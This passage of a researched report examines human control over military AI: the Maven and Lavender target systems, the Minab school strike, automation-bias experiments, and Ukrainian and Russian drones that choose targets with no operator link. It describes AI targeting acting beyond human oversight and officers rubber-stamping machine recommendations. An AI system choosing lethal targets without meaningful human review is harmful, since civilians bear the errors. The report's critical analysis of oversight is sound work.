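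This advantage disappears when the operator has to attend to individual robots again. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software was mixing real and simulated drones and could not be trusted to choose between them. The commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people nearby.

### Orders in plain language

OFFSET's commanders had to learn menus, hand controllers and a library of tactics. In 2026 the Pentagon was running a prize challenge for software that would let a commander direct a swarm in plain language instead. Speaking leaves the hands free, lets a commander give several goals and their order of priority in one sentence, and resembles the way officers already give orders to people.

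Those people fill in much that the order leaves out. An invented example of such an order is "Search around the market and stop any trucks heading for the bridge."

| Words | What the software has to settle |
|---|---|
| "around the market" | The square itself, or every street within 500 metres? |
| "stop" | Report the truck, block its way, or destroy it? |
| "any trucks" | Does this include a fire engine, or a lorry carrying families out of town? |
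| "heading for the bridge" | Already on the bridge road, or likely to turn onto it? |
| Nothing said | When does the order expire, does it replace the last one, and what happens if the radio link fails? |

The operator can answer the first question exactly by drawing a shape on a map, and has to answer the second by choosing "block" or "destroy" from a menu. A good lieutenant would ask about the third. Software that requested clarification on everything would be slower than the menus it replaced, but with no clarification it has to guess, and the commander may not find out that it did.

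People already gave spoken orders in OFFSET. A team member would tell the commander to survey a certain building, and the commander would turn this into a tactic with a definite place. With plain-language control, software does this translation, and there may be no trained person between the sentence and the swarm. The software also has to recognize the words correctly. Noise in the OFFSET command room ranged from about 51 to 82 decibels, the upper end roughly as loud as an alarm clock, and "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse even in a quiet room.

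One safeguard is to show the commander how the software has interpreted an order before anything moves: the area on a map, the kinds of vehicle covered, the permitted actions and the time limit. This would catch many mistakes. But it is management by consent, and commanders who have seen fifty correct interpretations may approve the next without reading it. For the decision to use force, a separate control with a fixed meaning would be safer than relying on the software's interpretation of a verb. In the MIT planner, destroying targets had a weight of zero until the operator ticked a box, and software should not be able to tick that box by interpreting "stop" as permission to destroy.

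### Moving vehicles and judging attacks

Most of these studies measure how many vehicles a person can keep doing useful work, which is a different skill from judging whether an attack is right. Under the fan-out formula, a drone that arrives on time has "acceptable performance" even if it is circling over the wrong house.

In the four-drone experiment, operators judged an attack mostly by checking whether the target was still on a list, and they did not have to decide whether it belonged there. OFFSET required even less judgment. Printed tags that looked like simple barcodes represented hostile fighters, civilians and bombs, and the robots read the tags and looked up what they stood for. A commander could therefore run a hundred robots without deciding whether a person in a doorway was a fighter. The goal-setting experiment came closest to requiring that decision, since operators looked at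 sensor views and labelled targets as friendly, hostile or unknown. But it had only ten targets in 20 minutes, and the simulated sensors never missed one or raised a false alarm.

The number of attacks a person can judge depends on how long each judgement takes, not on the number of drones. An operator at 70% utilisation works 42 minutes in an hour. If judging attacks is the operator's only job, the maximum number they can judge in that hour is as follows, using illustrative times for each judgement.

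| Time per judgement | Attacks judged in an hour |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 252 |
| 1 minute | 42 |
| 3 minutes | 14 |
| 15 minutes | 2 or 3 |

Suppose this operator has 20 drones, and each finds a possible target every 20 minutes. That makes 60 possible targets an hour. If the operator has 42 minutes of each hour to judge them and spends three minutes on each, 14 get judged and the other 46 have to wait or go to somebody else. To judge all 60 alone, the operator could spend no more than 42 seconds on each.

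## Maven and AI target lists: approving targets at speed

Like drones, software that searches satellite pictures, drone video and intelligence files can quickly produce more possible targets than one person can judge, and somebody still has to approve each target on the list. The best-known examples are the US military's Maven Smart System and the Israeli military's Lavender.

Maven and Lavender propose targets, and people decide whether to attack them, which puts both systems at about level 4 or 5 on the ten-level scale. Neither is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy defines these as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). Rickli complains that the UN talks on autonomous weapons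 are too narrow to cover either system.

Requiring a person to approve each strike is safer in principle than giving them a veto, but the difference can become very small. If a commander wants a thousand strikes by tomorrow and the software has already filled the list, approval becomes routine and only a refusal has to be explained. An approver with a few seconds and no separate source of information can do little more than a Patriot operator with ten seconds to veto.

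### From a yellow box to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. Palantir built the project's map-based program, the Maven Smart System. Every US regional command was using the system by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

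CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the screens, mostly from public demonstrations and Palantir's documents. The steps are roughly these:

1. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in a satellite picture or drone video and draws a yellow box around it. Analysts are responsible for checking the label.
2. A user moves the detection into the targeting workflow. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, this took a "left click, right click, left click".
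3. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one and orders the strike from the same program.
5. The user watches the result through drones or other sensors.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

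Step 3 resembles the ranked advice that Cummings and Guerlain tested for Tomahawks. Both concern how to hit a target, not whether to. Maven can also display civilian populations, but CSIS doesn't explain how they affect the ranking. It also doesn't say how many people must approve a strike, or whether they can see how old a picture is and who labelled the building.

An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people with Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercise result supports the claim about speed but is little evidence that rigor and judgment are preserved, because a team can match another team's output and still choose worse targets.

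Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports that Maven sped up target approval but identified tanks less accurately than soldiers did. One targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. The software has improved since then.

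The best argument for Maven is that it could give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, which is less than two minutes of analysis in an hour's work on a target. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend the whole hour on analysis, but would be back to two minutes per target if commanders asked for thirty times as many targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many targets as possible.

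It is hard to tell whether Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Shabibi describes a 2019 strike in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed and a commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men. The survivor said all three were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. The number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. Any rise in civilian deaths could also have other causes.

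### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. This was an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

Each decision would get that much time only if one team handled the targets one after another and had prepared none of them before the war. The table shows how the average changes with more teams and more preparation. The numbers of teams and the shares of targets prepared in advance are invented, and each team works around the clock on one target at a time.

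| Teams | All 1,000 targets reviewed that day | Half reviewed that day | A tenth reviewed that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 2 min 53 s | 14 min |
| 10 | 14 min | 29 min | 2 h 24 min |
| 40 | 58 min | 1 h 55 min | 9 h 36 min |

So for the same thousand strikes, reviewing each target could have taken a minute and a half or most of a working day. Planners had almost certainly prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, since bases and headquarters don't move and the US military keeps a database of them.

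The figure can't prove that reviews were careful either, because the table shows only the time available, and a team with an hour may still click "approve" after ten seconds. The facts can also change during a long preparation.

The pace after the first day may be more worrying. According to O'Connor, the total reached 13,000 within a month, or about 450 targets a day. That is roughly one every three minutes, slower than on the first day, but planners had presumably used many of their best-prepared targets by then, so a larger share of the rest would have been new.

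Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is better evidence of haste, but it does not measure how long anyone spent approving a particular target.

### The school in Minab

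On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, and attributed it to the United States. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead. Other counts range from 150 to 175.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 it became separate from the base and gained a fence, bright paint and playgrounds, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target, according to Just Security.

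Almost everyone who has investigated the strike agrees that this outdated label was part of the cause. They disagree about why nobody caught it.

One account is that the US military had the right information but did not use it. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's reporting that analysts could not update all their information before the strikes began. "Ignored" is a harsh word for the 2019 note, which apparently never reached the people choosing targets, though somebody was responsible for the lack of a connection between the two systems.

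Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to human failure. Reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite pictures with earlier ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

This may be too generous to the reviewers. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the military's imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that a 2018 satellite picture already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both are right, even the old imagery was recent enough to show a school. Reviewers may not have looked closely, or they may have seen what the label led them to expect, since a military base can also have a football pitch.

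Bloomberg's sources put more weight on over-reliance on AI. They said the site was among those Maven recommended for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. This would be an error of omission like those in Skitka's flight experiment, where students missed events that the computer didn't alert them to.

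Palantir denies that its software was at fault, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That is consistent with the error coming from an outdated label in a government database. But if Central Command's staff thought Maven was checking the data and Palantir thought that was someone else's job, nobody may have been checking it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

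No civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike, though these specialists were the people most likely to have caught the mistake. According to Erfan, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline makes a stronger claim than its text, which lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside AI. But EconoTimes also relays Bloomberg's finding that staff cuts contributed to the specialists' absence.

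These explanations are compatible. The outdated label probably made the school a target, and Maven put it on a list that the few people left had too little time to check. It is less clear whether the school would have survived without Maven. The label would still have been in the database, and a slower staff might also have trusted it. But a staff that could manage only a hundred strikes in a day might not have reached the school on the first day, and would have had more time to notice the playground.

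David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't tell us how much the person knew. Redirecting the missiles in flight would have helped only if somebody had realised that the building was a school.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Members of Congress had been asking for them since at least July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg learned that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Until the report comes out, the claims about over-reliance on Maven rest mainly on anonymous officials,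 some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or to protect it.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The error in Minab concerned a building, whereas Lavender marked people. Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 as suspects.

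One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names before approving the system for widespread use, and found that about 90% were correct. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would reveal the error if a woman was using a militant's old phone, but not if a male civil defence worker's calls and messages looked like a militant's.

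The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a public lecture in 2023, in which a senior officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas from data on known ones. The officer stressed that people still made the decisions. The denial about checking is harder to assess, because a rule can require independent verification while an officer with a long list spends 20 seconds on each name. The military and Abraham's sources could therefore both be telling the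 truth. Records of when officers opened and approved each name would help settle this, but the military has not published them.

An officer gave the 20 seconds as the time actually spent on a name, whereas Maven's 86 seconds comes from dividing a day by the number of strikes. The Lavender figure is therefore better evidence of hasty approval, although it comes from an anonymous source, describes one stage of the process and may not apply to every officer. Later stages included finding the person and choosing a bomb. According to Abraham's sources, these were largely carried out on the assumption that the name was right.

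### Do people check the advice?

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this with random advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), in one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 online. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian, then saw one again without its mark and had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

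When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. The robot's advice lowered their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and a more human-like robot gained only slightly more trust.

These participants were not soldiers, and they couldn't check the robot's advice because the marked picture had gone, leaving them with only a brief memory of it. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, but not that it was guessing. Someone who is unsure can reasonably follow an adviser who seems to know more. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people act when they can't check advice than of whether they check it when they can.

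Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used a larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then in most cases saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested, and participants were more willing to follow one that sounded competent.

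In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short course that shows officers what Maven can do might therefore make them worse at checking it. But the study did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different amounts of knowledge may also have differed in other ways. Participants also did not have to work through a list of a thousand targets.

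Of these experiments, the 2026 one by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin comes closest to testing serving officers. West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer in only about 8% of the easier trials where the AI was wrong. Holbrook's percentages are much higher partly because they measure how often people reversed any answer the robot disputed, whether that answer was right or wrong. The cadets' results are a hopeful sign for training, but the cadets are still students, and nobody was waiting for them to approve the next target.

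Participants in all three experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, so the results may overstate how independent people would be when using Maven. A Maven user may see the yellow box first. It would be easy to have analysts label a picture before the software shows its label, but this would make the work somewhat slower.

Having analysts read the file before seeing the AI's recommendation might not have saved the school in Minab. In the experiments, people started with their own evidence, which could contradict the computer. In Minab, the reviewers and the software apparently relied on the same outdated record, so an analyst could have reached the same wrong answer from the file alone. A useful approval screen would show the dates of the label and the latest picture side by side, and hold back any target whose label nobody had checked against a recent picture. Palantir's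 new function may do some of this automatically, but approvers could come to rely on it just as some reportedly relied on Maven.

Commanders could test whether officers are still reading the list by adding known mistakes to it, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks. If officers approved five of 20 planted mistakes, they would have missed a quarter of them. The planted mistakes would need to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the software would have to remove every planted target before anyone could order a strike on it. Without a test like this, a commander who sees that officers approved 98% of a list can't tell whether the list was good or the officers had stopped reading it.

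## Attack drones in Ukraine that choose targets within an area

An officer who approves a target in Maven can look at a picture of it. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, some drones attack things that nobody on their own side has seen. Others only finish an attack on a target a pilot has picked out on video. News reports call both kinds "autonomous", but the operator's job is very different for each.

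| | Last-stretch guidance | Choosing within an area |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator picks | One target, on live video | An area or a place, and sometimes a type of target |
| When the operator's part ends | At lock-on if jamming cuts the link, otherwise at impact | At launch |
| Whether the operator can call it off | Only while the link holds | Not after launch |

### When jamming cuts the link

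Pilots steer most small attack drones using video sent by radio, so a drone usually misses if the enemy jams the signal. With last-stretch guidance, the pilot locks on to a target in the video and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link is lost. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away told Reuters, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

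The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of seven companies' systems. Each drone flew 2 kilometres, locked on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and then had to hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven systems passed. The ministry stresses that a human still decides whether to strike.

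CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, reports that such guidance raised the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who had reasons to be optimistic, but even half the improvement would explain why pilots want the guidance.

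If a drone loses its link after locking on, nobody can call off the attack for the rest of the flight. According to CSIS, the distance at which software can recognise a target grew from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers those distances in 15, 50 and 100 seconds. Locking on from farther away gets more drones past the jammers, but the pilot has to identify the target from a worse picture. If the link fails at lock-on and a farmer walks up to the target vehicle half a minute later, the pilot won't see the farmer. A fibre-optic cable avoids this problem because jammers cannot block its signal.

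Still, a person has looked at this particular target and chosen it. The same drone may need only different software to choose for itself.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukraine had let drones choose their own targets about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays the interview. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, searched for targets in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", and attacked what they found. According to dev.ua, they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes before they began searching.

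The operators had no connection to the drones. "You cannot see the video, nothing," Kokhanovskyy said. They sent piloted drones afterwards to learn what had happened, and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out that those statements are still the only evidence. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

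Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and thinks Ukraine should change its ban on fully autonomous targeting, according to Small Wars Journal. On the other hand, he described something that the defence ministry's current rules forbid, and he is unlikely to have made that up at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The test probably happened, but his account of the results is harder to trust.

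The follow-up flight could show only what was dead or destroyed, not the attacks themselves. Ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, so some must have missed, found nothing or attacked the same target as another. That doesn't fit Kokhanovskyy's claim that "everything it sees will be killed". One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military that it was better off keeping people involved. Either that or the ban would explain why the test was not repeated.

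### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap plywood drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider lists three dead: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*, published the same day, reported two dead and nine injured.

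Seven weeks later, Andrew Kramer of The New York Times reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) that no pilot had guided the drone. Ukrainian officers and experts told him that its operators had programmed it to fly to this particular station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way.

The evidence for this is much better than for Bakhmut, but each piece has limits.

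| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | No pilot steered by radio | A fibre-optic cable, or a flight to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia minicomputer | The drone could analyse pictures on board | The computer may only have navigated |
| Pictures of the terrain stored on the computer | It followed landmarks | It may not have chosen a target |
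| Code for recognising targets such as propane tanks | It could choose a target | The public has only the investigators' description of the code |

The code matters most, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have every other feature in the table. The physical evidence that reporters saw came from drones other than the one that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed them two that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

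It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Russia was testing drones over Zaporizhzhia that pick their own targets, and likely that this was one of them. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that another Russian drone, the V2U, has no parts for operator control and selects targets independently. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that V2Us attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May. Both accounts also rely on Ukrainian experts.

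The drone failed to get round a building, as a piloted drone also could have, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the software mistook the victims for a target. People had already decided to send an explosive to a gas station in a city, and Kramer reports that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. A video link would have given someone a chance to see people running and turn the drone away, but operators who had chosen a gas station as the target might not have done so.

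Only the Ukrainians defending the city could stop the drone in flight, and it had no control link for them to jam. Three days after the attack, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed interception of a drone of this type, by small interceptor drones.

### What the operator can set before launch

When a drone has no link to its operator, the interface consists of the settings the operator enters before take-off and the launch control. The operator can limit harm by setting the area, time limit and target profile, and by deciding whether to launch.

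The area is the most useful of these limits, because a drone cannot attack people it never gets near. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes that commanders divide the map into cells. They would rate each cell's risk to civilians and friendly troops, then set how much a drone may decide there and for how long. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so the limits would still apply when jamming cuts the link.

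But the drone needs an accurate position. Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, and a drone's own estimate of its position drifts. If that estimate could be off by 300 metres, the drone has to keep its estimated position at least 300 metres from every edge of a cell one kilometre square to be sure of staying inside. That leaves a square 400 metres across, or 16% of the cell. Commanders would be tempted to reduce this margin.

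A time limit stops the drone from acting on outdated information about an area. For example, an operator might see no civilians in an area that civilian vehicles enter at random, once every two hours on average.

| Time since the operator last looked | How far a person can walk | Chance that a civilian vehicle has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.8 km | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 km | 22% |
| 2 hours | 10 km | 63% |

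The Bakhmut drones took about ten minutes just to reach their search area, so a short time limit greatly reduces the risk but can't eliminate it. In practice, the operator has to guess how often anyone comes by. None of the accounts of the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia attacks mentions a time limit, though battery life limits how long the drones can fly.

The target profile is limited because it describes what something looks like, while the law depends mostly on what it is and how people are using it. Defence Report gives two examples. Planners of the British drone Taranis, which was to search an area for targets matching uploaded images, had to ask when a troop carrier counts as a field ambulance. Russian troops in Ukraine have used civilian cars, motorbikes and scooters. A profile limited to tanks would exclude ambulances but also soldiers on motorbikes, and adding motorbikes to the profile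 would also include civilians who ride them.

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the Bakhmut drones had hardly any target profile. A soldier who dropped his rifle and raised his hands would have been just another detected object, and nobody would have been watching the video to accept his surrender. In Zaporizhzhia, the profile may have been quite precise, but a propane tank at a gas station can look just like one at an army depot.

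The remaining human decision is whether to launch. Its advantage over the approvals and vetoes in earlier cases is that the commander can take more than ten seconds to make it. Carey argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine’s judgment through a human signature". A commander who spends an hour deciding whether to open a cell to autonomous attacks may exercise more judgement than such an operator. But the commander has to judge every attack the drone might make in a single decision, and cannot take any of them back.

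### Who will be there later

How much an operator can know at launch about who is in the area depends heavily on the place. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, where drones make movement close to suicidal. Few civilians go there by choice, so an operator who launches into a heavily contested part of it has good reason to expect mostly soldiers. Some of those soldiers may be on the operator's own side, however, and some civilians refuse to leave their homes even at the front.

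An operator can't know who will be at a city gas station at a given moment but can be almost certain that somebody will be. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the Russian operators "selected a target category, not a victim". If Kramer's sources are right, the operators also chose a specific address and could foresee that civilians would die there.

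The hardest cases are areas that soldiers and civilians share, such as a supply road 50 kilometres behind the front that carries army trucks and families. An operator could watch the road for a week and still not know whether the next lorry would be carrying shells or furniture. With a live link to the drone, someone could at least look at the lorry before the drone attacked it.

### Arguments over letting drones choose

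Ukraine wants more autonomous drones partly because its drone pilots are in danger. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, amid attacks by Russia's elite drone unit Rubicon. Front-line units have 50–60% of the soldiers they should have. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, wanted to take drone operators off the battlefield, with full autonomy as the final goal. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he makes the same argument for combat in general. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza adds that no deaths from those attacks were known.

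Much of this, though, is an argument for moving pilots away from the front. Fedorov's more immediate goal was to let them fly from anywhere in the country, which would protect them almost as well as replacing them. Letting the drone choose its target has a further advantage when jamming cuts the link before the pilot can lock on, or when an army has more drones than its pilots can supervise.

Fedorov has also called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" that will protect the countries that have them, according to razomua.media. The comparison is doubtful because the Molniya's computer costs a few hundred dollars and Russia can buy it through resellers.

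Kramer reports that some experts defend self-targeting weapons on humanitarian grounds and think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit. This is a good argument if the drone replaces a shell aimed at the same spot and does not attack when it detects a civilian. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a square kilometre for a target, since the drone can hit people whom the shell would have missed. The argument is strongest for interceptors such as Ukraine's Octopus, which destroys incoming drones without a person approving each shot. Those drones have nobody on board, although their wreckage can still land in populated areas.

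Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, called the Russian drones "a risk for the whole world". Mako worries about escalation, because if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences. Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, objects even to a weapon that works well. According to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), he thinks human decisions stop being meaningful when people don't know how the machine reached its decision or how current its information was.

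Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on systems whose behaviour people cannot predict. Matthew Rosenquist, a security strategist, takes a middle position in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). He accepts the use of autonomous weapons against military targets but wants enforceable rules against aiming them at civilians. Those rules would cover an attack on a gas station, but not a good-faith mistake about which area to search.

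Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that nobody can verify afterwards what a drone without a link saw or targeted. Carey proposes recording who classified each cell, when, and for how long. Those records would show whether the order was reasonable, but not whether the drone followed it. A log on board a one-way drone normally blows up with the drone, and the AI Molniya that Ukraine intercepted carried a separate circuit to destroy it if someone opened the cover. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some of the drones failed to explode.

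GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interview from March 2025, reports that people in every branch of Ukraine's military kept humans in the loop because they didn't yet trust the technology. Better software could overcome this practical objection, but not Moyes's.

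## Whether weapon interfaces weaken the operator's sense of responsibility

The people who launched the ten drones near Bakhmut saw nothing of the attacks, and a Tomahawk operator in Cummings's experiments saw only a red column in a table. Do people who kill through displays like these feel less responsible for the deaths, and does that make them less careful?

Using the Tactical Tomahawk as a case, Cummings (2003) suggested in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* that a "user-friendly" weapon interface could act as a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets users detach themselves from the harm they cause. They might then decide faster and with less thought for the consequences. The 2004 paper extended the argument to weapons that need people only to change goals, and the 2006 paper gives the fullest version. All three papers make a claim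 about whether operators feel responsible, and an operator who feels no responsibility for a death can still be responsible for it.

### The moral buffer argument

Cummings builds the argument in four steps.

1. Distance lowers resistance to killing. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, holds that soldiers often refuse to kill hand to hand and almost never refuse to fire from far away. Video screens and thermal sights add a "mechanical" distance to the physical one.
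2. People credit computers with agency. When automation acts by itself and gives little feedback, airline pilots ask "Why did it do that?", as they might of a colleague. A computer that seems to decide can also seem to be at fault.
3. Large organisations spread responsibility. People put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing, and an operator in one compartment may barely know what the whole mission is for. Cummings's lecture slides, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, add the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands" and the use of the computer as a scapegoat.
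4. A weapon's screen combines all three. The victim is far away, the computer makes a recommendation, and other people have a share in the decision. Cummings suggests that the computer becomes one more member of the group, and that people can offload responsibility onto it too.

Cummings expects the effect to be strongest in well-trained officers with the authority to choose, because they will be the ones redirecting weapons in flight.

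Cummings distinguishes the moral buffer from moral disengagement, a similar concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Moral disengagement is a mental process in which people switch off their self-censure to do something they would normally condemn. A moral buffer is an object or procedure that makes this easier by blurring who did what. An officer who decides that everyone in a building deserves to die is morally disengaging, with or without a computer. If a display shows the officer only a building number and a recommended missile, it acts as a moral buffer, and the officer may never need an excuse for the strike. Designers have little influence over the excuses people make, but they can change what the display shows. The distinction also means that a display can hide the victims without making its users care less about them, so its effect on users has to be tested.

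### A cartoon dog and a hospital computer

Cummings's best-known example is a Microsoft Excel-based program for planning cruise missile missions. Its help feature was a happy cartoon dog, though its users were probably mid-career officers. Cummings thought the dog made it easier to feel detached while "planning certain death". Even if planners are under stress, Cummings argues, making the job more fun is the wrong way to reduce it.

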